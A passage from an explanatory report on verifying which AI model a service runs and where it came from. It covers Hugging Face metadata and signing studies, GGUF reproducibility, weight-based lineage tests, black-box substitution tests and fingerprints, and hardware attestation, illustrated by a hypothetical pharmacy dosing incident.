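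Across about 152,000 models, mostly ones that at least one user had "liked", publishers gave 12,514 different dataset names, but the researchers could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. Publishers often gave incomplete names, for example by leaving out the organisation that owned the dataset.

Information also disappears when people build on a model. Jewitt and colleagues measured this with copyright notices, which common open-source licences require people to keep when they redistribute a model. Few models came with both a full licence and a notice. Public applications used those models in 2,104 cases and kept the notice in only 121 (5.75%). Copying a notice takes seconds, so developers who drop it are unlikely to pass on a lineage record, such as a list of hashes, unless their software does it for them.

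Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied a different gap, missing information about how a publisher made one model from another. Across 317,133 language models, more than half of the entries for the licence and for the method (such as fine-tuning or quantisation) were empty. They wrote software that predicts the missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags. For example, a fine-tuned model's configuration file often lacks general text-generation settings and has new task-specific ones, and these differences help the software predict the method.

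Software that fills in missing metadata fields with predictions raised the number of traceable chains of methods from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three-quarters of the final chains depend on its predictions. It predicted the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. The software could help an overseer decide where to look, but the five fields it fills in do not include the name of the base model, so it would not have revealed that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

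### Bills of materials made from public pages

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested whether public model pages hold enough information for a useful AI bill of materials. They ran a free OWASP tool on each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads the model's page, writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, and scores it out of 100.

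| Category | Points available | Average share of fields filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic identification, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card, such as datasets, limitations and safety risks | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

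These averages add up to about 57 points. The tool then deducts points for missing fields that it classifies as important, which lowers the mean score to 54.31. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. Every model gets 20 points for the required structure, because the tool supplies that part itself.

Almost every bill of materials had its model description field filled in, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Datasets appeared in 39.35% of the bills, compared with the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues found across the whole site. Publishers of widely used models probably document them better, although the two studies also collected the information differently.

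The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Seven model card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every bill, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had described an intended use. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. Their results also include no field for a base model or a hash of the weights, so an investigator could not tell what a model was made from, even if its bill had the highest score.

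### How many publishers sign

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites where developers share ordinary software. The table gives the paper's figures for 2023.

| Site | Policy on signing | Items signed | Valid signatures among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
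| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, and support removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No position | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, people signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million updates to models, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Researchers could not find out why the others failed because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys. Each signature also covered only one update, so a model could contain both signed and unsigned changes.

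These figures are now out of date because they predate the OpenSSF format and NVIDIA's decision to sign the models in its catalogue. In July 2026, Kliukovkin cited that catalogue as evidence that publishers have begun to use the format, but one large catalogue does not show what share of all models is now signed.

The comparison between sites still suggests what makes developers sign. They signed nearly everything where the site required it, and made no detectable errors where a dedicated tool handled the signing. Well-known cyberattacks and new government guidance had no measurable effect on signing. Developers who had signed a package once tended to keep signing it.

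### The converted file that people run

A developer's signature on a model's original weights does not cover the files that many people run. Someone else, often a volunteer, quantises the weights into a smaller file for ordinary computers, commonly in a format called GGUF. The developer's signature cannot show whether that file is a faithful copy, a careless one or a different model.

Whoever converts a signed model into a smaller file can sign that file too, but they could also sign a file made from the wrong model. To confirm that the file came from the signed original, a third party has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

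Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders have enough information to do that. The same original can produce many different GGUF files, depending on:

- the recipe, which sets how precisely to store each part of the model;
- the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text;
- the build environment, which includes the version of the conversion program, the type of processor and the way the program rounds numbers.

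When calculating a × b + c, some processors round only once, at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.014 gives 1.5 if rounded once, but 1.4 if the product is first rounded to 1.4. Across billions of weights, small differences like this produce a file with a different hash, even though both conversions were done honestly.

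Liu and Tsai checked the 200 most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found usable files in 198. None fully recorded the build environment, and the GGUF format has no field for it, though 19 pages mentioned the version of the conversion program. For up to 148 of the 198, the original weights and any calibration file were available in principle, so only the build environment was missing.

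The researchers then tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections, all by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. After they added the exact recipe and the right rounding behaviour, they exactly reproduced the weights in seven files on one type of processor and five on another. This shows that a conversion can be repeated, so the result of 0 out of 198 reflects what publishers disclose.

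The missing details are also small. Software can read the recipe from the header of the finished file, and the rounding behaviour is a single setting. However, publishers need to supply the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one from the same sample text, they got slightly different numbers, and a conversion that used them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The eighth file came from an older version of the conversion program, and none of the six setups the researchers tried could reproduce it.

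Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest with the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment and other parts such as the tokenizer. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish the result in a transparency log, so ordinary users would not have to repeat it. They also want the conversion program to round consistently by default. In their test, this made the output identical on both types of processor and had no measurable effect on the model's quality.

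In the pharmacy case, the company compressed its own fine-tuned model, so the investigator can demand the calibration file and the build settings before repeating the conversion. A match with the recorded hash would confirm the conversion, but not the fine-tuning before it. A mismatch could mean that the company named the wrong model or that the investigator's computer rounded differently, and the investigator can't tell which without a record of the build environment.

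### Inferring a parent from the weights

Fine-tuning changes every hash but usually changes the weights only a little. Someone with both models can therefore test whether one came from the other, even if the company recorded nothing.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, present one such test. Their reasoning is that a parent model's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning removed or altered. The test works as follows:

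1. Subtract the child's weights from the parent's. The difference represents what fine-tuning changed.
2. Add that difference to the weights the parent had before its own training. This gives a third, artificial model. If one weight started at 0.10, became 0.50 in the parent and 0.45 in the child, its value in the artificial model is 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.15.
3. Put the same questions to all three models and convert each model's answers into a list of numbers.
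4. Use a small neural network, trained on known parents and children, to combine the child's numbers with the artificial model's numbers. Then measure how closely the result matches the parent's.

If the two models are unrelated, the difference between their weights does not correspond to any fine-tuning, so the combination should match the parent poorly. In one group of image classifiers, true parents typically scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57, and unrelated models below 0.2.

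For language models, the researchers used versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that people had published on Hugging Face, and asked 300 questions five times each. The test detected 97% of true relationships in the Llama family and 99% in the Qwen family, and wrongly linked 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. An earlier method that compares only the weights detected about 80% and wrongly linked 33% and 21%.

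These error rates are low enough for checking one suspected parent, but too high for searching the whole site. If the investigator compared the company's model with 1,000 unrelated models, a 2% error rate would produce about 20 false matches. A company's statement is therefore useful even if nobody trusts it, because it gives the investigator one claim to test.

The test requires the full weights of both models. Shang and colleagues assume that a trusted authority would obtain the suspect's weights through a legal complaint. The investigator could get the weights this way, but the pharmacies could not. Identifying the model behind a hosted service from its answers alone is a separate problem.

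It also needs the parent's weights from before its training, which developers rarely publish. The researchers did not have these for their Llama parents, so they used the released Llama 3.1 as the starting point and tested models fine-tuned from other fine-tuned versions of it. The pharmacy company fine-tuned an open-weight model directly, so the investigator might have to ask that model's developer for the starting weights, which the developer might not have kept.

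Quantisation adds another difficulty, because the investigator would have to convert the compressed weights back to ordinary precision before subtracting them, and the result would contain small errors throughout. Shang and colleagues found that modest random noise in the weights barely affected their test, which is encouraging, but quantisation errors differ from random noise. The investigator would do better to get the uncompressed model, if it still exists, from the company.

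### Distillation

Methods that compare weights don't work for distilled models, because the student inherits no weights from its teacher. The student may also have a different number of layers, which makes it impossible to subtract one model's weights from the other's.

Suppose the drug-information company had also fine-tuned its assistant on 50,000 answers about medicines from another company's hosted model. If that model often misplaced decimal points, the assistant could have learned the error from it. A weight comparison would correctly identify the open-weight base model as the parent, but it would not reveal the hosted model that the error came from.

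Shang and colleagues tried to get around this by distilling a second time. They trained a new model, with the same structure as the suspected original, to imitate the student, then ran their usual test on the new model. The table shows how often this worked for students of different quality. The original model's accuracy was 89.9%.

| Student's accuracy at its task | Share of true relationships recognised |
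|---|---|
| 65.4% | 76% |
| 50.3% | 54% |
| 48.6% | 36% |

The researchers describe 76% detection as "almost perfect", which is too generous for a method that misses about one case in four. The experiment also used small image classifiers, not language models, and the distillation results omit the rate of false matches, which would matter a great deal in a dispute. The researchers acknowledge that unrelated models can have similar knowledge because their training data overlaps. A model's resemblance to a teacher model is therefore weak evidence that anyone copied the teacher.

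For now, records are likely to be the best evidence of distillation. The company's training data records could identify the model that generated the 50,000 answers, and the teacher model's provider might have logs of a customer requesting them. A hash of the dataset would help only if the company also disclosed where the answers came from. Few publishers name their datasets, so an overseer should not treat a record that omits a teacher model as evidence that there was none.

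### Neglect or deceit

Most of the gaps appear to come from neglect. The most direct evidence is from *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026), which surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them. Of the publishers who answered a question about what kept them from documenting their models fully, 64.1% said time pressure was often or always a factor, and 38.5% said the same of technical complexity. Only 12.8% cited competitive concerns that often, and 10.3% said that details of the base model were proprietary.

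A weakness of the survey is that publishers who hide a base model are unlikely to admit it or even to take part. Of the about 700 publishers invited, 50 responded.

Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations and found that only seven included both the full licence text and a copyright notice. An organisation gains nothing by leaving out its own copyright notice, so carelessness is a more natural explanation than deliberate omission.

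Some information that seems to be missing is recorded where users don't expect it. In the survey, 65.0% of publishers said they put test results in a general "readme" file, while users most often looked for them in the model card. Automated counts that read only certain fields will miss such entries and understate how complete the records are.

There is much less evidence about false fields than about blank ones, because the large counts show whether a publisher named a base model, not whether it was the right one. Few people would notice a false name. To check a base model, 60.0% of the publishers and 40.0% of the users in the survey relied on tags and model cards, which the model's publisher writes. Only 24.0% and 14.7% audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. It is therefore unknown how often publishers lie about lineage.

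These findings also come from people who chose to share their models publicly. The drug-information company never shared its model, and unlike a volunteer on Hugging Face, it has a motive to misdescribe its base model once a child has been hurt. The investigator could reasonably attribute a field left blank before the accident to carelessness, but should check any explanation the company gives afterwards against the model's weights.

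## Can outside tests show which model is answering?

A signed model folder does not show which model answered the pharmacies' questions. Customers see only the text a service returns and, from some services, token probabilities (how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word).

Outside tests try to identify the model from this material. Researchers developed them mainly to detect model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can charge for a Llama model with 405 billion weights but run the one with 70 billion to save money. Substitution can also be innocent, as when a busy service sends some requests to another version to spread the load.

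### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A model can answer the same question in several ways, because the software chooses each word partly by chance. A test therefore has to compare patterns across many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The tester puts the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings, and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

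Their measure of the difference is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single question it is:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are answers from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a tester asks the trusted copy and the service for a random number. The copy answers 7 in 80% of cases and 3 in the other 20%, while the service gives each number half the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Long answers rarely match exactly, so for ordinary text Gao and colleagues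 count the positions where two answers agree.

Two samples from the same model will also differ slightly. To check whether the MMD is unusually large, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The service fails the test if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so an honest service has about a 5% chance of failing.

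In simulations with 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers serve particular models) for four Llama models. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. All the endpoints run by Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang, one of the co-authors, co-founded Together and disclosed this in the paper. Each test cost less than a dollar.

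Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo is from Llama-3 8B. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights. A change of settings could also cause that, so the distance does not mean that Perplexity had swapped in another company's model.

### One answer per question

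Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer from the service to each question:

1. The tester puts a question to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
2. Software scores every answer by how improbable its words are according to the trusted copy.
3. It records where the service's answer ranks among the copy's 100 answers, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
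4. The tester repeats this for 100 questions and checks whether the fractions are evenly spread.

If both run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the service runs a model that chooses less expected words, the fractions bunch towards 1. A formula called the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. For n fractions in ascending order, r₁ to rₙ, it is:

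ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four questions, the evenly spaced fractions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible value, about 0.02. The fractions 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61.

The scoring uses the trusted copy's internal probabilities, so the tester needs that copy's weights. This limits the method to open-weight models, unless a company shares its weights with the tester.

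### Small changes and ordinary variation

Quantisation is hard to detect because a compressed model gives nearly the same answers as the original. Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD-based test, using 100 answers from the service for each. The table shows how often each test detected quantisation, averaged over cases in which the compressed model supplied anything from none to all of the answers.

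| Model | Stored at | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Both tests allow a false alarm rate of 5%, so a detection rate of 4.9% is no better than chance. Gao and colleagues had better results with 8-bit models, but they collected 250 answers and let the models vary their wording more. Cai and colleagues also tried software trained to recognise a model's writing style. It distinguished compressed models from the originals with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. A standard exam didn't distinguish them either, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%.

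These tests compare typical answers, so the drug-information company could pass even if it compressed its model further than it admits. The disclosed and deployed versions could still differ on a rare question about a child's dose.

Ordinary serving can also make the same model's outputs differ. Cai and colleagues told several services to choose the most likely word every time, which should remove randomness. Across 100 questions, the services' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of small differences in graphics processor arithmetic and providers' software. Zhu and colleagues found that a Hugging Face service left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test flagged the service every time, because the missing space shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged it about 21% of the time.

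Token probabilities are better evidence than text, and Cai and colleagues consider them sensitive enough to reveal even quantisation. But a tester needs the original weights for comparison, and many services withhold the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock provided none, and OpenAI provided them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

Substitution is harder to detect when only some of the answers come from a different model. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when an 8-bit version supplied a fifth of the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask services for random numbers and strings, and estimate what share of the answers came from another model. When that share was 30%, they detected it 85% of the time with a false alarm rate of 1.7%, for pairs of models different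 enough to test. But their method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to quantisation and differences in low-level software, so a very sensitive test may flag nearly every provider.

### Hidden system prompts

Many providers add their own system prompts, which can make an honest provider fail these tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five models with three system prompts each, leaving the weights unchanged. The MMD test wrongly reported a different model in ten of the 15 trials, and the rank test did so in eight. For three of the five models, a system prompt containing a single space was enough to cause this error in the MMD test.

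Their alternative is based on which tools a model chooses. Many models can call on outside programs, such as a calendar or an email service. AgentProv offers the model several tools that would do the same job and records how often it picks each one. Wang and colleagues then compare these frequencies with a trusted copy's, using the same kind of calculation as in the random number example. With 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, the test distinguished all 630 possible pairs of 36 models. It raised one false alarm in the 15 trials with system prompts.

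The three tests often give different results on live services. Wang and colleagues tried them on nine endpoints through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Seven endpoints passed AgentProv, two passed the rank test and one passed the MMD test. Five of the nine showed signs of hidden prompts, which may explain some of the failures, but nobody outside the providers knows which results were right.

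A test failure caused by a system prompt is a false alarm if the investigator only wants to know whether the company swapped the weights. But a test that ignores system prompts could miss a change like the one that affected Grok. The pharmacy investigator would want to know about both kinds of change. AgentProv also works only if the assistant uses tools and lets the tester see which ones.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

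A tester who suspects a substitution may also want to know which model is answering. The tester can compare the model's fingerprint, a record of its habits, with the fingerprints of many other models.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages for things such as a random number, a favourite colour or a city. Models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

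Bruckner measured the distance between fingerprints on a scale from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (no answers in common). The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. A cut-off between these values can serve as an identity check. The check rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones at the cut-off where these two error rates are equal.

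Ten of the 34 pairs of providers offering the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by saying that these providers differ more than two distinct models "typically do". A typical pair of different models is much further apart than the closest 5%. The paper also lists harmless explanations for the differences, including updated weights and authorised quantisation.

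Fingerprints can also suggest that one model was built from another. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found the same resemblance with different questions, but points out that it does not prove that one model came from the other. Bruckner's method is also generally unreliable for tracing a model's origins, as it assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

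Parikh's questions ask for one-word examples, such as a smell or a poet. The method counts how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then finds the model most likely to have given a new set of answers. To score one answer for a model, it divides (n + 0.1) by (N + 0.1V), where n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers all the models gave.

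Suppose one model named "petrichor" as a smell in six of eight attempts, a second model never did, and V is 20. The score is 6.1/10 = 0.61 for the first model and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for the second, so a single "petrichor" favours the first by 61 to 1. With forty such answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time. System prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method always chooses one of the 94 models on its list, so it will mistake an unlisted model for the most similar one on the list.

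### When there is no trusted copy

Outsiders cannot run a closed model because its developer keeps the weights private, but they can test a reseller by comparing it with the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* with unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints had the fingerprint of a different model from the one advertised. The consequences could be serious in medicine. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

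Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of two methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one used. LLMmap, a fingerprinting method, wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

This approach fails if the developer is the suspect, because there is no independent service to compare with. The drug-information company is in that position, since nobody else has its model. The open-weight base model is not a suitable reference, because even an honest service would probably fail the test. Gao and colleagues could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

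The investigator can, however, load the weights that the company handed over onto separate hardware, using the company's system prompt and settings, and put the same questions to that copy and to the live assistant. Comparing the answers would test the missing connection between the signed files and the running service. But because the company supplied the reference copy, the two would also match if it handed over the wrong weights and ran those same weights in its service.

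### What a result is worth as evidence

A failed test alone justifies only suspicion. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and that a test has Bruckner's error rate of 7.3% in both directions. It would catch about 37 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 70 of the other 960, so only about a third of the flagged endpoints would be serving the wrong model. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a failure does not prove substitution or misconduct, and advise auditors to look for other evidence.

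Parikh found that 92 of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter matched their claimed models, then investigated the other four.

| Claimed model | Closest match | Further evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | It called itself Gemma 4, and its bills matched Gemma 4's | Gemma 4 under another name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Other providers' K2.5 also resembled K2 with reasoning turned off | Probably the right model with a different setting |
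| Mistral Small 3.2 | A later Mistral Small, or Mixtral 8x22B on one repeat | Both Mistral Small releases produce identical bills | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B, then Grok 4.5 on repeats | It reasoned at unusual length, but its bills fitted DeepSeek with added text | Unresolved |

Bills can help identify the model because providers charge by the token, and different models split the same message into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the supposed Llama endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. These match Gemma 4's counts exactly, while the real Llama 4 Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and within a week it no longer listed the endpoint.

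In that case the evidence nearly proves a mismatch, because the answers, the model's own account of itself and the bills all point to the same model. The model's account would be weak evidence on its own, because Cai and colleagues found that a system prompt could often make a model claim to be another company's. None of this shows whether the provider made the switch deliberately.

No result from these tests proves which model is answering. A pass means only that the tester found no difference on a particular set of questions, and an 8-bit version of the model might also have passed. A dishonest provider could also treat suspected test questions differently from ordinary ones, which is partly why Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments.

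A test result also applies only to the time of the test. Even if the investigator tests the assistant in July and it matches the company's folder, it may have been running different weights at 10:14 on 3 June. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that continuously queries endpoints and records when their behaviour changes. If an auditor had been monitoring the assistant this way since May, the records could show whether its behaviour had changed between the accident and the July test, but not which weights it was running on either date.

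## Can hardware or cryptographic proofs tie an answer to a particular model?

The investigator could not determine from outside tests which weights the assistant had loaded at 10:14 on 3 June. That evidence has to come from the machine that produced the answer, in a form that its operator cannot easily fake. One option is an attestation from a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that Atlas used. Another is a cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model to get an answer), which shows mathematically that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Companies already sell services that run large models in trusted execution environments with little loss of speed. Cryptographic proofs require less trust in hardware, but they usually take far longer to produce than the answers they cover.

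### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a machine show someone elsewhere what software it has loaded. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe the usual procedure. If the drug-information company ran its assistant in a trusted execution environment, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. These hashes are the measurement.
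2. The investigator's software sends the server a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The protected hardware puts the measurement and the challenge into a report and signs it with a key that ordinary software cannot reach.
4. The investigator's software checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD.
5. It compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce.

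Without the challenge, the company could replay an old report from a day when the server had loaded different software.

Recent processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor has a matching protected mode and signs its own report. Large models therefore no longer have to run outside the protected hardware, as they would have in the Atlas prototype.

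The processor measures the program at startup, but a server usually reads the model's weights from disk afterwards. A basic report can therefore show that the server loaded the right program, but not which model the program then opened.

### What one service measures

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in protected environments on NVIDIA hardware, has published a detailed account of how it closes this gap. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes what happens when one of its servers starts:

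1. The processor measures the firmware, which is the first code to run.
2. It measures the core of the operating system and its startup settings. Those settings include the hash of a configuration file.
3. The startup software checks the configuration file against that hash.
4. The operating system checks the weights against a root hash in the configuration file.
5. The startup software checks NVIDIA's attestation for each graphics processor and stops the machine from starting if a check fails.

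The processor measures the hash that the weights must match and the code that enforces the match, not the weights themselves. If the code works, this is nearly equivalent to measuring the weights.

*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) explains how a model gets a root hash. The packaging software splits the model into four-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in stages until only one, the root hash, remains. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but its root hash is only 32 bytes. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system recalculates the hashes that lead from that block to the root. If they do not match, the read fails and the model cannot load.

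Checking every block as the model loads is stronger than checking a signature once after a download, because someone who controls the disk could replace the files after that single check. In Tinfoil's own tests, the block checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer. They don't slow down answers, because they end once the model is in the graphics processor's memory.

For a public model, anyone can download the same files, run the packaging software and compare root hashes. Outsiders could not do this with DoseChart 2.1, because the company keeps its weights private. Its customers could confirm only that the root hash had stayed the same. But the investigator can demand the folder of weights and calculate the root hash from it. A match with the server's attestation would connect the folder to the running service.

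A report that the investigator requests in July describes the server only in July, just as an outside test would. Tinfoil reduces this problem by publishing the expected measurement of each release in Sigstore's transparency log. Its customers' software checks the server before sending a question, so a pharmacy that used this software on 3 June should have reached only an approved release. Keeping the report from that check would be safer still.

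The measurement covers a system prompt only if the company builds the prompt into the measured software. If the company's website adds the prompt to each question before sending it to the protected server, a prompt change like the one that affected Grok would not alter the measurement.

Tinfoil also offers some evidence of coverage. Customers' questions go first to a router, which also runs in a protected environment. The router publishes a list of every model it serves, with the release, the expected measurement and the servers that passed the check. An overseer could use this list to find every server running a given release behind that router. The list would not include a copy that the drug-information company ran elsewhere.

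### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation can give strong evidence about privacy but much weaker evidence about the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish measurements of all the code on these servers in a public log. An iPhone sends data only to a server whose measurement matches a release in that log.

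Apple protects model files against tampering in the same way as code. It promises to publish the operating system, applications and other executable files for inspection, but makes no such promise about the weights. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about how the server treats personal data without being able to examine the model.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in their independent study, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They tested Apple's model between December 2025 and early March 2026 and wanted to be sure it had not changed, particularly since Apple's plans for a new model became public in January. They repeated some of their earlier questions and got the same answers. They used this kind of outside test, which can miss small changes, even though the service has some of the most elaborate attestation in the industry. They also point out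 that researchers can't rebuild Apple's published programs from source code to confirm that the two match.

### Signing the answer

A report on a server does not identify the answers that came from it. Tinfoil ties the encrypted connection to the protected environment, so the pharmacy's software can verify which server it is connected to. But the connection leaves no signature that the pharmacist could later show to a court.

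Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes a service that signs every answer with a key it creates inside the protected environment at startup. The attestation report includes the matching public key, which shows that the signing key came from that environment. The pharmacist could save the answer, the signature and the report, and the investigator could check them months later.

How much this proves depends on what the signature covers. For a single question, Chantasantitam and colleagues propose hashing the question, the model, the tokenizer and the answer, and adding the graphics processor's report. For a conversation, they also hash the earlier messages, because these affect the next answer. Hashing a very large model for every question would be slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at startup and reusing the result.

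With such a signature, the investigator could show that model c41f answered this question with this dose. Few other records would link the output to the weights so directly. The signature would also be easier to keep than a full log, because it contains hashes instead of the child's age, weight and medicines. But the pharmacy would have to save the exact text of the question and the answer.

A provider's billing records could help even without signed answers. Tinfoil's records include the model, time, request identifier and server, but not the question or answer. They could show that the pharmacy's account had reached a particular server at 10:14, but the investigator would need another record of the server's answer.

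### Attesting training and audits

The same hardware can provide evidence of what happened to a model before its release. An earlier system called Laminator ran training, inference and calculations about datasets inside a protected part of an Intel processor, then signed measurements of the inputs and outputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that it worked efficiently for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but not for large language models. Everything had to stay inside one protected area, which had no graphics processor and too little memory for a large dataset.

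Chantasantitam and colleagues designed a framework for language models, using a protected virtual machine and an H100. It can attest to fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and individual answers. In the pharmacy case, the hardware could attest to both steps between base model e230 and the compressed model c41f, so the link would no longer depend on the company's own signature.

Large datasets are the difficult part, because training software usually leaves them on an unprotected disk and reads the records in random order. An ordinary running hash would change with that order. The researchers instead multiply the records' hashes together and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever order the software reads them in. The software also adds each record's position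 to the record before hashing it, so nobody can rearrange the dataset undetected.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead below 11% for common operations, in addition to the overhead of the protected environment itself. It was higher for large datasets that stayed on disk. Calculating statistics about a collection of books took 332 minutes without the measurements and 577 minutes with them, an increase of about 74%. The paper gives 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the new total. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the measurements added about four seconds to a run of more than five and a half hours.

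Protected environments could also let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing its developer the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this for safety tests and acknowledges that the method depends on trusting hardware providers. If a laboratory's attested result and the pharmacist's signed answer both contained the hash c41f, the investigator would know that the deployed model was the one that had passed the test.

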